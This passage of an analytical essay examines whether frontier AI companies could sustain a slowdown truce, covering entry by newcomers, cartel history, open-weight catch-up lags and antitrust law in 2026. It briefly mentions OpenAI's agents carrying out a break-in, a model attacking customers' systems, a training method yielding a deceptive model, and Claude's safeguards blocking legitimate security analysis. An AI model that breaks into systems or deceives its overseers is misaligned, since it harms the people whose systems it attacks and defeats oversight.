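A newcomer also has no history of cooperation to protect. In the earlier example, each of five companies loses 10 a round by holding back and gives everyone a benefit of 4. A sixth company that races gets 20 a round from their restraint, but would get only 14 if it joined them. The five can threaten to resume racing unless it joins. But each of them still gains 10 a round from the truce and would get nothing if they all raced, so the newcomer has reason to doubt the threat.

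### Entry shortens the future

Suppose that in each round there is a chance e that a newcomer arrives and ruins the truce for good, whether or not anyone has cheated. If no one cheats, the truce then lasts another round with probability 1 − e, so the discount factor in the earlier formulas becomes δ(1 − e). The next table starts from δ = 0.9 and uses the price-fixing model, in which cooperation requires more patience when there are more firms.

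| Chance of ruinous entry each round | Effective discount factor | Most firms that can keep a truce |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.90 | 10 |
| 10% | 0.81 | 5 |
| 20% | 0.72 | 3 |
| 30% | 0.63 | 2 |
| 45% | 0.495 | none |

A 30% chance of entry therefore leaves enough patience for two firms but too little for four, which need 0.75. Quick detection also helps. If the chance of entry is 30% over six months, two firms can keep a truce when rivals take six months to respond to cheating, four can when rivals take three months, and 13 can when rivals take one month.

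The formula assumes that the worst a newcomer can do is send everyone back to racing, so it is too optimistic if racing also keeps newcomers out. With the standard payoffs, if two companies in a truce have a 30% chance each round of losing everything to a newcomer, the truce is worth about 8 points to each. Racing is worth 10, so they would rather race. For neither company to gain by cheating, the chance of entry would have to be below about 13% a round.

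### What ended real cartels

Price-fixing cartels are the best-documented attempts by rivals to hold one another back for years. Levenstein and Suslow (2006), in *What Determines Cartel Success?*, reviewed the research and found that cartels lasted about five years on average. Many collapsed within a year, but many lasted five to ten years, and a few lasted decades.

Levenstein and Suslow compared case studies of 50 cartels in 19 industries. Entry by outsiders was the main cause of breakdown in just over a third of the cartels. Disputes over terms ended about a quarter, and wars and legal action ended another quarter. Cheating, which economists since Stigler have mostly worried about, ended fewer than a tenth.

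In statistical studies of larger samples, entry and substitute products ended between 16% and 41% of cartels, while cheating and disagreement together ended between 24% and 59%. These studies do not separate secret cheating from open quarrels about who should get what, so they neither contradict nor confirm the case studies.

In a later paper, *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do* (2010), Levenstein and Suslow examined 81 international cartels that American or European authorities had convicted since 1990. The cartels lasted 8.1 years on average. Investigations, or a member's application for amnesty, ended 66 of them. Of the other 15, seven collapsed because producers outside the cartel were growing and six because of cheating. The cause was unknown for two.

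Entry probably also played a part in some of the amnesty cases. Rhône-Poulenc, a French chemicals company, belonged to one cartel in methionine, an additive for animal feed, and another in methylglucamine. It confessed only to the methionine cartel, which no longer had much effect on prices because Monsanto had entered with a new liquid version and refused to join. The two members of the methylglucamine cartel controlled the whole world market.

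Vitamin B6 is the clearest case of entry. Chinese producers' share of the world market rose from 3% in 1991 to 48% in 1993. By the first half of 1994, the cartel's members had concluded that their agreement was no longer viable and decided to end it.

Cartel members tend to get better at settling disputes as the cartel ages, but the risk of entry grows because outsiders have more time to respond to high prices. Levenstein and Suslow also cite an argument that cartel members neglect profitable innovations, which gives newcomers another opportunity to enter. This argument applies even more directly to AI companies, since a truce between them would mean deliberately leaving some capabilities undeveloped.

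Thirty-six percent of the 81 cartels tried to keep newcomers out, for example by refusing to license technology, buying the entrant or starting a price war against it. Barriers to entry mattered a great deal. American salt producers repeatedly tried to collude in the nineteenth century, sometimes with help from state governments, but each attempt collapsed within a year or two because others could easily start making salt. AI companies that kept a truce would have to give up one of their best defences against a newcomer, which is to release a better model.

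In the later study of 81 cartels, those that had punished a member were about four times as likely to collapse in any given year as those that had not, excluding cartels that the authorities broke up. Cartels with a scheme for compensating members whose sales fell short were about a seventh as likely to collapse as those without one. Retaliation may be a symptom of a failing cartel rather than a cause, but these figures give little support to the idea that rivals maintain cooperation by punishing each other often.

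All this evidence is biased, because researchers mostly see cartels that prosecutors caught or that left good records. Cartels also differ from an AI truce because their high prices reward any outsider who can make the product, while restraint at the frontier of AI rewards only a company that can get close to it.

### How fast do newcomers catch up?

Several have done so since 2023. xAI (now SpaceXAI), DeepSeek and Moonshot AI all started that year, and all three are now frontier developers.

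Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, give a rough measure of how far behind the followers are. An open-weight model took more than a year to match GPT-4, according to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*. DeepSeek's R1 came out four months after OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1-preview, although it did not fully catch up. In October 2025 the research organisation Epoch AI put the average lag at three months on its index of general capability, and in May 2026 it found that the lag had averaged four months since January.

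Other measures give longer lags. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page reports that in October 2026 the best open-weight model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, was 6 to 7 months behind in cyber capabilities. *How far behind are open models* compares public benchmarks with private ones and suggests that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two, which would make Epoch AI's four months nearly eight.

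A lag in months also doesn't show how far ahead the leader is in capability. In June 2026, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the Artificial Analysis index, matching a model OpenAI had released 3.4 months earlier (yaroslavvb, 2026, *How far behind is open-source AI?*). Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had already scored 60.

These lags limit what a truce can achieve. If the leaders halve their speed while a follower four months behind keeps going at full speed, the follower closes half a month of the gap each month and catches up after eight months. By then the frontier is four months behind where it would have been. So slowing down, like pausing completely, delays the frontier by no more than the follower's lag unless the follower slows too.

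### What keeps others out

Training a frontier model takes more money, computing power and electricity than most companies can get. In 2024 xAI built a data centre in Memphis with 100,000 AI chips in about four months. At roughly $30,000 and 700 watts each, the chips alone would cost about $3 billion and could draw about 70 megawatts, before cooling. Leading companies have since built much larger sites. These requirements rule out most startups, but xAI's example suggests that a newcomer with a very rich backer can meet them, and so could an established technology company or a company with government backing.

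Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, list further advantages for companies that deploy first, besides having a better model to help with their own research. Users' prompts and corrections help improve the next model, and customers find it hard to switch once an AI system has learned their habits and become part of their work.

Most of these barriers weaken when the leaders hold back. A company that delays a release collects less user data and gives a rival time to win customers who will later be reluctant to switch. The cost of chips and power remains, but it can't keep out a newcomer with enough money, and the truce itself may give one a reason to enter.

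### More companies, less safety

Newcomers could also make a race more dangerous when no truce exists. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Speed raises a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while safety lowers the chance of "doom" but slows the firm down. In the model, if the same total resources are spread across more firms, the firms together spend more on speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in disaster.

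In the model, firms expect to gain from achieving AGI until the market passes a critical size, after which they expect to lose but race anyway, as in the "suicide region" described earlier. A simplified example with invented numbers shows how extra firms can cause this. Suppose the winner gets 100 if there is no disaster, every firm loses 20 if there is one, and each firm in the race adds five percentage points to the chance of disaster. If all have an equal chance of winning, each of four firms expects 0.8 × 25 − 0.2 × 20 = 16, while each of eight expects 0.6 × 12.5 − 0.4 × 20 = −0.5. A firm that drops out of the eight gives up its chance of the prize but still faces a 35% chance of losing 20, so it expects −7 and does better by staying in.

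The effect of giving each firm more resources also changes at the critical size. More resources always bring AGI sooner. But according to a summary by the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy (2026), they can make the outcome safer when there are few firms, because each can then do more safety work while also moving faster. Limits on computing power could therefore make the outcome less safe in a small industry and safer in a crowded one.

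Once new entrants push the number of companies past the critical size, all of them would be better off if nobody reached AGI, so they have more reason to want a truce. But the truce also becomes harder to maintain, because each company has to trust more rivals.

Choi and colleagues study the timing of release instead. Two firms each decide whether to deploy an AI system now or later, without knowing if it is safe. A firm that waits can test its system first, but the tests may be wrong. A firm that deploys early learns for certain whether its system is safe and wins a larger market share. It can withdraw the system if it proves unsafe. The two systems' risks are correlated, since companies build AI in similar ways.

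This leads to two kinds of mistake, judged by the firms' joint profit. If the tests are good, early deployment teaches the firms little, so they would earn more together by waiting. Each may still deploy early to take market share from the other, which Choi and colleagues call a race to the bottom. If the tests are poor and the systems are very similar, each firm can learn from the other's release, so both may wait when they would earn more together by deploying early. Choi and colleagues call this "insufficient entry", where "entry" means deploying early, not a new company joining the industry.

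A stronger first-mover advantage or more similar technology makes the race to the bottom more likely. As the technology becomes more likely to be unsafe, the outcome shifts from racing to insufficient entry, and then to a point where nobody deploys early, with or without competition. Insufficient entry is an opportunity for an outsider, because the outsider can wait for the leaders to find the dangers and then copy what turned out to be safe.

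Neither model relies on repeated play. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that if one company convincingly commits to going slower, its rivals should slow down too, because the race has become less intense and not because they fear retaliation. The two papers therefore help explain why companies might want a truce and how adding companies changes the danger, but they are not evidence that repeated dealings can sustain a truce.

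### Do the leaders want to keep newcomers out?

Critics of pacing suspect that the leading companies welcome rules because rules would protect them. David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of spreading fear to win regulation that would hurt startups. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* (2026) argues that burdensome rules would "strangle new companies in the cradle" because only rich companies could meet them. It adds that Anthropic is paying the consultancy Accenture $1 billion over five years to evaluate it. If a rule required every developer to spend at that rate, $200 million a year, few newcomers could afford it.

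The article also argues that pacing would let loss-making companies cut their spending without being overtaken. That is a fair point about their motives, and the history of cartels gives it some support. Levenstein and Suslow describe cartels that persuaded governments to exclude outsiders through regulation, export tariffs or antidumping duties.

The usual reply is that rules can be limited to the largest developers. California's 2025 law on frontier AI, for example, covers companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and places its heaviest duties on those with over $500 million in yearly revenue. Such rules cost a small startup nothing. The American Conservative points out that a 1930s plan for government-backed cartels, by Gerard Swope of General Electric, also exempted firms with fewer than 50 employees. But $500 million in revenue is a far higher bar, and Swope wanted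 to keep prices up, while Amodei's stated aim is to reduce a danger.

Exempting companies below a size threshold does not fully answer the charge that restraint protects the leaders, because any serious challenger will eventually cross the threshold. It could still catch up under a ceiling on capability, but a limit on the rate of progress would keep it behind. Critics therefore have a stronger case against a rate limit that applies to newcomers as soon as they cross the threshold. Leaders could respond by accepting a ceiling instead, or by letting followers move faster until they catch up.

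A firm's support for regulation is poor evidence of its motives. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, common rules reduce the pressure on each firm to sacrifice safety, so a firm could want them without being public-spirited or trying to exclude anyone. If rules did keep newcomers out, as the charge of exclusion implies, that would ease the worry that newcomers will undo a truce. The leaders' restraint would last longer, although the public would have less competition.

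There is also a safety argument for newcomers. Hugging Face used the open-weight model GLM to analyse a break-in by OpenAI's agents because Claude's safeguards blocked such work, according to The American Conservative. Restraint that left only a few tightly controlled models available could also make defence harder.

### Chinese developers

Chinese companies are the hardest to fit into any of this. They are already close to the frontier, American rules do not bind them, and American companies can see less of what they are doing. Several publish their models' weights, so their progress also helps newcomers elsewhere. The leading American companies cannot easily threaten them with a race, because they are already trying to catch up as fast as they can.

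The American companies could try to bring the Chinese developers into the truce. In the price-fixing model, a truce among all nine American and Chinese frontier developers needs a discount factor of about 0.89, compared with 0.80 for the five American ones. Other companies, such as Tencent or Xiaomi, could still enter. With a discount factor of 0.9, a chance of ruinous entry of only 2% a round would be enough to break the nine-company truce.

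The Chinese companies may be less able to exploit a truce than their short lags suggest. The American government restricts their access to advanced chips, although this is again outside enforcement. Anthropic has also accused DeepSeek and other Chinese developers of copying Claude, though it has an interest in making that accusation, and nobody has established how much of their progress comes from copying American models. If much of it does, they will slow down when the American companies do, and a truce could gain more time than the lags suggest.

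If the Chinese companies don't slow down, a pause by American companies is useful only for as long as their lead lasts. A joint pause of three months fits within both Epoch AI's and Amodei's estimates of the lag, but a pause of nine months fits only within Amodei's estimate of 6 to 12 months. Open-ended restraint by American companies alone would work only if the Chinese developers were much further behind than anyone estimates.

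## What does competition law allow?

Competition law, which Americans call antitrust law, exists largely to stop rivals from agreeing to compete less. A truce among AI companies could count as such an agreement, even if its purpose were to prevent a disaster. American law lets each company hold back while it watches whether its rivals do the same, which is the core of the repeated-game argument. But the talks, inspections and agreed penalties that would make restraint more reliable could be illegal.

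### Agreements in restraint of trade

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits "every contract, combination ..., or conspiracy, in restraint of trade". Because every contract restrains the people who sign it, the Supreme Court has long applied the section only to unreasonable restraints. Anyone who sues under Section 1 must prove that separate companies made an agreement and that it restrained trade unreasonably.

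Courts condemn a few kinds of agreement, such as price-fixing, without hearing any justification. Lawyers call these illegal per se. Courts judge most others under the rule of reason, weighing the harm to competition against the benefits.

In *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), the Supreme Court said that courts ordinarily condemn agreements to limit output per se, as they do price-fixing, because both are so likely to harm competition. The Court did not apply that rule to the limits on televised college football in the case, because a sports league cannot exist unless its teams cooperate to some extent. But it still struck the limits down under the rule of reason.

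Felstead (2026) argues in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that a court might treat a coordinated pause as an output restriction, because rivals would be promising one another not to build or sell new models. It might not help the companies much to reply that customers would keep every model they already had, because the law also protects competition to develop better products. In 1969 the Justice Department accused American carmakers of conspiring to hold back pollution-control equipment. The carmakers settled, so the case left no ruling on when rivals may agree to slow a technology down.

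Private plaintiffs who win an antitrust suit collect three times their losses. Federal prosecutors can treat a per se violation as a crime, with up to ten years in prison for individuals. State attorneys general can also sue, even if the federal government doesn't object to the agreement.

### Why acting alike is lawful

Under Section 1, companies may watch one another and independently decide to do the same thing. In *Theatre Enterprises v. Paramount* (1954), a suburban cinema near Baltimore complained that every major film distributor had refused to give it new releases. The jury found no conspiracy. The Supreme Court upheld the verdict and said that parallel behaviour does not by itself prove an agreement or break the law.

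In *Brooke Group v. Brown & Williamson* (1993), a dispute between cigarette makers, the US Supreme Court said that tacit coordination, through which firms in a concentrated market may in effect share monopoly power by recognising their common interests, is "not in itself unlawful". The Court also doubted that firms could do it well, because they must rely on ambiguous signals that rivals may misread, especially when the market is changing. The laboratory markets described earlier, where four or more firms never cooperated without talking, support those doubts.

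*Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) made it harder to sue over a suspected agreement between competitors, because plaintiffs must now allege facts that make the agreement plausible before the case can go ahead. Telephone subscribers claimed that the regional phone companies had agreed to stay out of one another's territories. The Supreme Court threw the case out because each company could just as well have stayed out for its own reasons.

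An AI company may therefore pause, watch its rivals, and start again if they keep racing. Tit for tat and grim trigger are both lawful as private policies.

Announcing such a policy is riskier. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which shares enforcement with the Justice Department, can charge a company with inviting a rival to collude even if the rival never accepts. In 2006 it charged Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupon inserts, after the company's chief executive told analysts on a conference call the terms on which it would stop a price war with its only competitor, and Valassis settled. An AI company that publicly says "we will slow down if you do" makes a similar offer, though about safety rather than price.

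Judges also look for plus factors, which are circumstances that make an agreement more likely than coincidence. In September 2026 a federal judge in Illinois refused to dismiss a case against twelve makers of containerboard, the material used in cardboard boxes. According to A&O Shearman's *District Court Denies Cardboard-Makers’ Motion To Dismiss In Price-Fixing Class Action* (2026), the plaintiffs alleged seven rounds of parallel price increases, and the judge found an agreement plausible for six. She gave weight to how closely the increases followed one another and to the public announcements that preceded them. The plaintiffs also said the twelve controlled at least 85% of the market.

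In mid-November, Judge Noël Wise of the Northern District of California let consumers proceed with a suit against Samsung, SK hynix and Micron over cuts in the supply of memory chips. The companies said that competitors in a concentrated market naturally watch each other like hawks. Wise answered that the allegations were "more akin to hawks flying in formation" (The Vanguard USA, *DRAM Antitrust Suit vs Samsung, SK hynix, Micron Moves Ahead*, 2026). Four years earlier, an appeals court had upheld the dismissal of similar claims against the same three companies.

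Neither ruling found that anyone broke the law, because at this stage a judge only decides whether the allegations, if true, would be enough to support a claim. But the AI industry has some of the same features, including a small number of companies and public statements made close together. A company that pauses after an accident in its own systems, and records its reasons at the time, should face much less legal risk than one that pauses on the same day as three rivals.

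### Ranking the designs

The most developed proposal for a joint pause comes from Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, who call it coordinated pausing. It works in five steps:

1. Developers test their frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. When a model fails, its developer pauses further work on it.
3. Other developers receive notice and pause work on similar models.
4. Researchers investigate the dangerous capability and find ways to reduce the risk.
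5. Work resumes once the models meet safety thresholds set in advance.

The scheme resembles a truce in which a failed test triggers a stop. Nobody has to choose a permanent ceiling, so the scheme addresses some of the problems Fearon raised about settling terms. The legal risk depends on how firmly the developers commit to it. The next table extends Felstead's comparison of several versions.

| Design | Agreement between rivals? | Likely treatment in the US | What it adds to a truce |
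|---|---|---|---|
| Each company pauses alone | No | Lawful | An example that rivals may or may not follow |
| Companies share safety information | Yes, but not to limit output | Rule of reason, usually low risk | Earlier warning of dangers, but no limit on speed |
| Each company contracts with the same auditor | Arguable | Uncertain | Pauses that rivals can trust |
| Companies sign a pausing pact | Yes, to limit output | Possibly illegal per se | Agreed triggers, inspections and penalties |
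| A statute requires the pause | No | Lawful | A binding rule, but a government enforces it |

Sharing safety information is the easiest kind of cooperation to defend, because companies that swap warnings still decide for themselves what to build. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) suggests that they may have used only publicly released models because they feared legal scrutiny. Testing unreleased models would have taught them more, but it would also have revealed their plans to each other, and courts are wary when competitors exchange such information.

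**A common auditor** is harder to classify. The auditor runs the tests and triggers the pauses under a separate contract with each company, so no company has formally promised its rivals anything. Felstead considers this more defensible than a pact, but notes that one firm's failed test would still hold back another firm's products.

A company will probably sign a truce only if it knows that its rivals are signing too, since pausing alone gains so little. In *Toys "R" Us v. FTC* (2000), a retailer had persuaded several toy makers, one at a time, to restrict what they sold to discount warehouses. Each had been reluctant to go first and wanted assurance about the others. A federal appeals court accepted that as evidence of an agreement among the toy makers. If AI developers paused only after getting similar assurances, those assurances could make the pause illegal.

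Companies can reduce this risk by making each auditor's contract worth signing even if no rival signs one. Anthropic, for example, adopted embedded evaluators without waiting for other companies. Holland & Knight, a law firm that has analysed pacing agreements, notes that embedded evaluators do not require competitors to coordinate. Evaluators could publish their findings instead of passing them privately to rivals, so that customers and regulators could use them too. But if each evaluator reports only on its own company's promises, a rival still has to decide alone how to respond.

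A formal pact carries the greatest legal risk. Felstead points out that the features that would make a pause work, such as commitments, duties to notify, verification and consequences for cheating, would also prove that an agreement existed.

Competition law also limits how companies can punish a cheat. Each company may resume the race, hire the cheat's researchers or publish evidence against it, as long as it decides to do so alone. If several companies agreed to stop sharing safety methods with the cheat, they might be taking part in a group boycott, which can be illegal. A jointly funded deposit that a cheat would forfeit, like the one in *Refundable Deposits*, would put the penalty in writing. If a truce relied on more than companies imitating each other, they would be creating evidence against themselves.

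Even a promise to stop competing with a rival and help it, like the one in OpenAI's charter, could raise problems under competition law. If OpenAI only stopped competing, that would be a unilateral act. But Felstead argues that helping would presumably need the other company's consent, which might make the arrangement an agreement to restrict output. He adds that the clause is too vague to judge without more specific facts.

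### Can safety be a defence?

The leading case is *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society's code of ethics barred engineers from competitive bidding, on the grounds that low bids would tempt them to cut corners and endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". In the Court's view, Congress had already decided that competition produces better results, so an industry could not defend an agreement by arguing that competition was bad for it.

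The argument for pacing AI development sounds uncomfortably similar. Companies say that competition leads them to neglect safety, so they should compete less. Good motives do not help much either. In *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990), lawyers who defended poor people in Washington refused new cases until the city raised their fees. They argued that better pay would improve their clients' defence, but the Court held the boycott illegal per se without deciding whether this was true.

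Even under the rule of reason, a judge considers only how an agreement affects competition in a market. Most people harmed by an AI disaster would be outside the transaction between an AI company and its customers, so American courts are least equipped to consider developers' main reason for restraint, which is harm to third parties. Felstead allows that a court might be more lenient with monitored pauses that follow failed tests, because the risks are catastrophic and fall largely on third parties.

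The companies would do better to present safety as a feature of the product. Customers want models that do not attack their systems, and shared standards can help them compare products. The Supreme Court accepted in *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988) that private safety standards can benefit competition if they rest on objective expert judgment and the procedure keeps interested companies from biasing the result. Allied Tube lost because it had packed a meeting with its supporters to keep a rival product out of an electrical code. A capability threshold written by independent experts would be easier to defend in court than one negotiated by the heads of five companies.

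Competition law may also allow restraint that is a minor part of a larger joint project. If two companies jointly tested a dangerous capability and agreed not to release the affected models until the tests were over, they could argue that the delay served the research. Courts usually judge such side-restrictions under the rule of reason. Holland & Knight similarly says that a court would view a promise to invest jointly in safety research, with each company setting its own timetable, very differently from a promise to slow down together. But changing the wording doesn't change what the companies are doing, and the safer version leaves out the promise to slow down together, which is the one that matters for a truce.

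### The class action

On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei published his essay on pacing, users of AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in the federal court for the Northern District of California. The four named plaintiffs pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini and want to represent everyone in the country who does. They say the companies illegally agreed to slow development and so reduced the value of the subscriptions, according to AP's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). The complaint dates most of the alleged coordination to 12 September, when the heads of the other three companies publicly endorsed Amodei's proposals.

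The plaintiffs object to companies that "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability", as Huamani (2026) reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*. They do not object to a company slowing down by itself, or to companies asking the government for regulation or even an antitrust exemption. They also cite the July statement by employees of the leading companies, which mentioned the "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. The statement is ambiguous evidence because it suggests that the companies might want an agreement, but the employees were asking the government to act, and the courts generally protect joint appeals to government, even from rivals who would profit from them.

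The central question is whether public endorsements amount to an agreement. The plaintiffs have a useful precedent in *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939). A cinema chain had written to eight film distributors asking them to impose restrictions on other cinemas, and each letter named all eight. The distributors then did much of what it asked. The Supreme Court ruled that they need not have spoken to one another. It was enough that each knew the plan called for joint action and went along with it. A public essay followed by public approval partly resembles this sequence.

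But the distributors had a specific request to follow, whereas the AI companies' heads endorsed a slower pace without naming a rate or a date. A court may therefore conclude that the heads shared an opinion but had not agreed on a plan. In an unrelated case about Google's dealings with publishers, a judge wrote that "an expectation is not an agreement", according to Search Engine Journal's *Judge Acknowledges Publisher Harm But Dismisses Google Antitrust Claims*. Vagueness makes a promise weak in a repeated game, but it could also protect the people who made the promise from antitrust liability.

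The plaintiffs also have to show that they lost something. That may be difficult, since the companies hardly slowed the products their customers pay for and were still releasing major models every few days in October and November.

SpaceXAI tried to separate its part of the case and to invoke arbitration. On 27 October the plaintiffs asked the judge to refuse (Koenig 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). The judge denied the request to separate, according to *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action* (Mathur-Ashton, 16 November 2026). The ruling keeps the four companies together as defendants but does not settle whether they agreed to anything.

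A case against Microsoft suggests that winning on such preliminary questions does not reliably predict the result. ChatGPT users claimed that Microsoft undermined OpenAI by making it use only Microsoft's cloud. A federal judge in California refused to send their claims to arbitration but dismissed the antitrust claim, according to Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed*.

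AI companies also face a lawsuit for the opposite reason. *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Boston 25 News) reports that on 12 November, consumer and online safety groups asked a San Francisco court to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceXAI from developing or deploying new models. The groups rely on California's unfair competition law and allege that the companies cannot prevent catastrophic harm. If the groups won, the companies would not be conspiring by all stopping, because they would be obeying a court order, but the halt would then rest on outside enforcement rather than on repeated interaction or reputation.

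### The argument over an exemption

Amodei wrote that the government need not take part in the companies' discussions but would have to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or new legislation before beginning. OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said that the company had already been working on safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*.

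The two chief executives may have had different conduct in mind. Without a waiver, companies can probably discuss how to test a model, but it is much more doubtful that they can jointly limit how fast they train new ones. A waiver for conversations might not cover a promise that came out of them. By early October, AI companies had gone further and asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown (Koenig, 2026, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*).

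The headline's phrase comes from FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson, who said, "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging," according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*. He meant that established companies would be protecting themselves from newcomers, the charge examined in the previous section. At Georgetown University on 15 September, he described his suspicions as his personal opinion. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption "a ruse".

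Other officials are sceptical of an exemption because they think safety work does not need one. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, suggested that existing law could accommodate coordination on safety and promised a meeting to any company with a concern. His predecessor under President Biden, Jonathan Kanter, said that the law does not prohibit legitimate collaboration on safety and security, and that companies do not have to coordinate to make safe products. Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC under Biden, considered existing law sufficient to deal with dangerous products and said that AI is not exempt from it.

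These officials served presidents of different parties, so the companies should not expect a change of government to produce an exemption easily. In the remarks Mondaq quotes, no official promises that a joint slowdown would be legal. Mondaq concludes that a company may pace its own models, but that a coordinated slowdown raises greater concerns.

### Existing protections

Two American statutes and one policy statement offer partial models. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act protects joint research. Courts must judge qualifying projects under the rule of reason, and plaintiffs can recover only their actual losses, not triple that amount. The act could cover joint safety testing, but it excludes agreements that restrict output. Felstead suggests that Congress could amend it to allow such restrictions if they have a proven link to reducing a risk, are temporary, and are subject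 to review.

The **Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015** goes further, but for a narrower activity. Under the act, exchanging information about cyber threats for security purposes "shall not be considered a violation" of the antitrust laws. Companies could argue that this covers warnings about AI systems that hack other companies. Warnings about a model that helps to design weapons would fit less well, so Felstead recommends an explicit provision for AI.

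A 2014 policy statement by the Justice Department and the FTC explains that companies can usually share technical information about cyber threats without raising antitrust concerns. It distinguishes this from information about prices, output, costs and strategic plans. By that distinction, a company could warn its rivals that a certain training method had produced a deceptive model, but telling them that it would delay its next model by three months would be riskier.

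In December 2024 the agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaborations among competitors, which had described safe zones for low-risk projects. Ferguson, then an ordinary commissioner, voted against the withdrawal, so his suspicion of an exemption does not mean he opposes all guidance. The agencies have since opened a joint public inquiry into collaborations, and several submissions asked them to protect safety work. In September 2026 the Justice Department was considering updated guidance on AI safety.

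A company can also ask the department for a business review, in which officials say whether they would currently challenge a specific proposal. Neither guidance nor a review binds private plaintiffs or state attorneys general, although a judge may find the agencies' reasoning persuasive. A later administration can change the agencies' position, as the withdrawn guidelines show, so only Congress can give companies lasting protection.

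### Rules outside the United States

An American exemption would not protect the companies in Europe. Article 101 of the European Union's founding treaty prohibits agreements that restrict competition, including those that limit "technical development". It also covers "concerted practices", in which companies replace the risks of competition with practical cooperation without reaching a formal agreement. Mayer Brown's *Antitrust At Scale* (2026) reports that EU officials think a concerted practice or an exchange of information is enough to bring a case over pricing algorithms. European courts still let companies adapt intelligently to what their rivals do, so tit for tat without contact should be lawful there too.

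One European case shows how the rules could apply to a slowdown. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond what the law required. Daimler avoided a fine because it had revealed the arrangement. The carmakers held back a technology that would have reduced harm, whereas AI companies would be holding back one that might cause it. Still, the case shows that the Commission can punish an agreement about the pace of innovation even if nobody fixes a price.

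The other case is more encouraging for AI companies. Article 101(3) exempts an agreement that meets four conditions:

- It improves products or promotes technical or economic progress.
- Consumers get a fair share of the benefit.
- It contains no restriction that the benefit does not require.
- It leaves substantial competition in place.

In 1999 the Commission used this exemption to approve an agreement in which washing-machine makers stopped producing and importing their least efficient models but still competed on everything else. It counted society's benefit from lower pollution as well as users' savings on electricity bills.

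A pact among AI companies to withhold models that failed a safety test might be defensible under EU competition law, partly because it would benefit users. A disaster would probably harm many of the companies' own customers. An open-ended limit on all frontier training would be harder to defend, because the companies would have to show that a narrower measure would not work. They would also have to decide for themselves whether their agreement was legal, since the EU stopped approving agreements in advance in 2004. If they got it wrong, each could face a fine of up to 10% of its worldwide revenue.

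China's Anti-Monopoly Law would also be an obstacle to a truce that included the Chinese developers. It forbids competitors to agree to restrict the development of new technology, though it allows exemptions.

### How much is law, and how much is fear?

Antitrust law does little to stop a company from pausing alone, admitting outside evaluators or publishing its safety research. Companies have done these things without needing an antitrust waiver, so competition law is a weak reason for others not to. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the antitrust lawyer Evan Miller concludes that companies have more room for collective safety work than the argument over a waiver implies.

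Fear of lawsuits matters more for information that is both safety-related and commercially sensitive. Triple damages make even an unlikely defeat expensive. Suppose an agreed slowdown made a subscription worth $1 a month less to 10 million people for six months. They would lose $60 million, and a court could award them $180 million, all of which they could collect from any one defendant. That is small for a company worth hundreds of billions, but business customers could sue as well, and lawsuits take years and expose internal messages. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) advises companies to think carefully before making any voluntary commitments. Such advice can discourage cooperation that a court would have allowed.

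Competition law itself is the obstacle to a formal pact. An agreement between rivals to delay new models would carry a legal risk that a friendly remark from an official would not remove.

The repeated-game formulas help to show when a pact might still be worth it. Suppose that each company expects the pact to cost it f points a round in legal risk, and that a company that leaves to race avoids this cost. With the standard payoffs, the truce holds when

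δ ≥ (2 + f) / 4.

If the companies watch each other from outside and need a year to respond to cheating, δ is about 0.31 in the earlier example, and no truce holds even if the legal cost f is zero. A pact with inspectors that cuts the response time to a month raises δ to about 0.91. The truce then holds if the legal cost is no more than about 1.6 points a round, over half of the 3 points that each company earns by holding back.

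The formula probably makes the pact look better than it is, because a company that leaves is still liable for what it did as a member. American law also rewards the first member of a criminal cartel to confess by sparing it prosecution. That reward would matter little for a publicly announced pact, but it would undermine any secret understanding about how to interpret the pact.

Congress could remove most of the legal problem by requiring developers to pause when a model passes a specified capability threshold, because the companies would then be obeying a law. Felstead calls this the cleanest solution, though unlikely in the near term. Without such a law, the companies can find out how much of the obstacle is real by asking the Justice Department to review a plan. Officials can only review a concrete proposal, so the plan would have to set out which capabilities it covers, when the pause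 starts and ends, and who checks compliance.

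## The tests applied to the slowdown of autumn 2026

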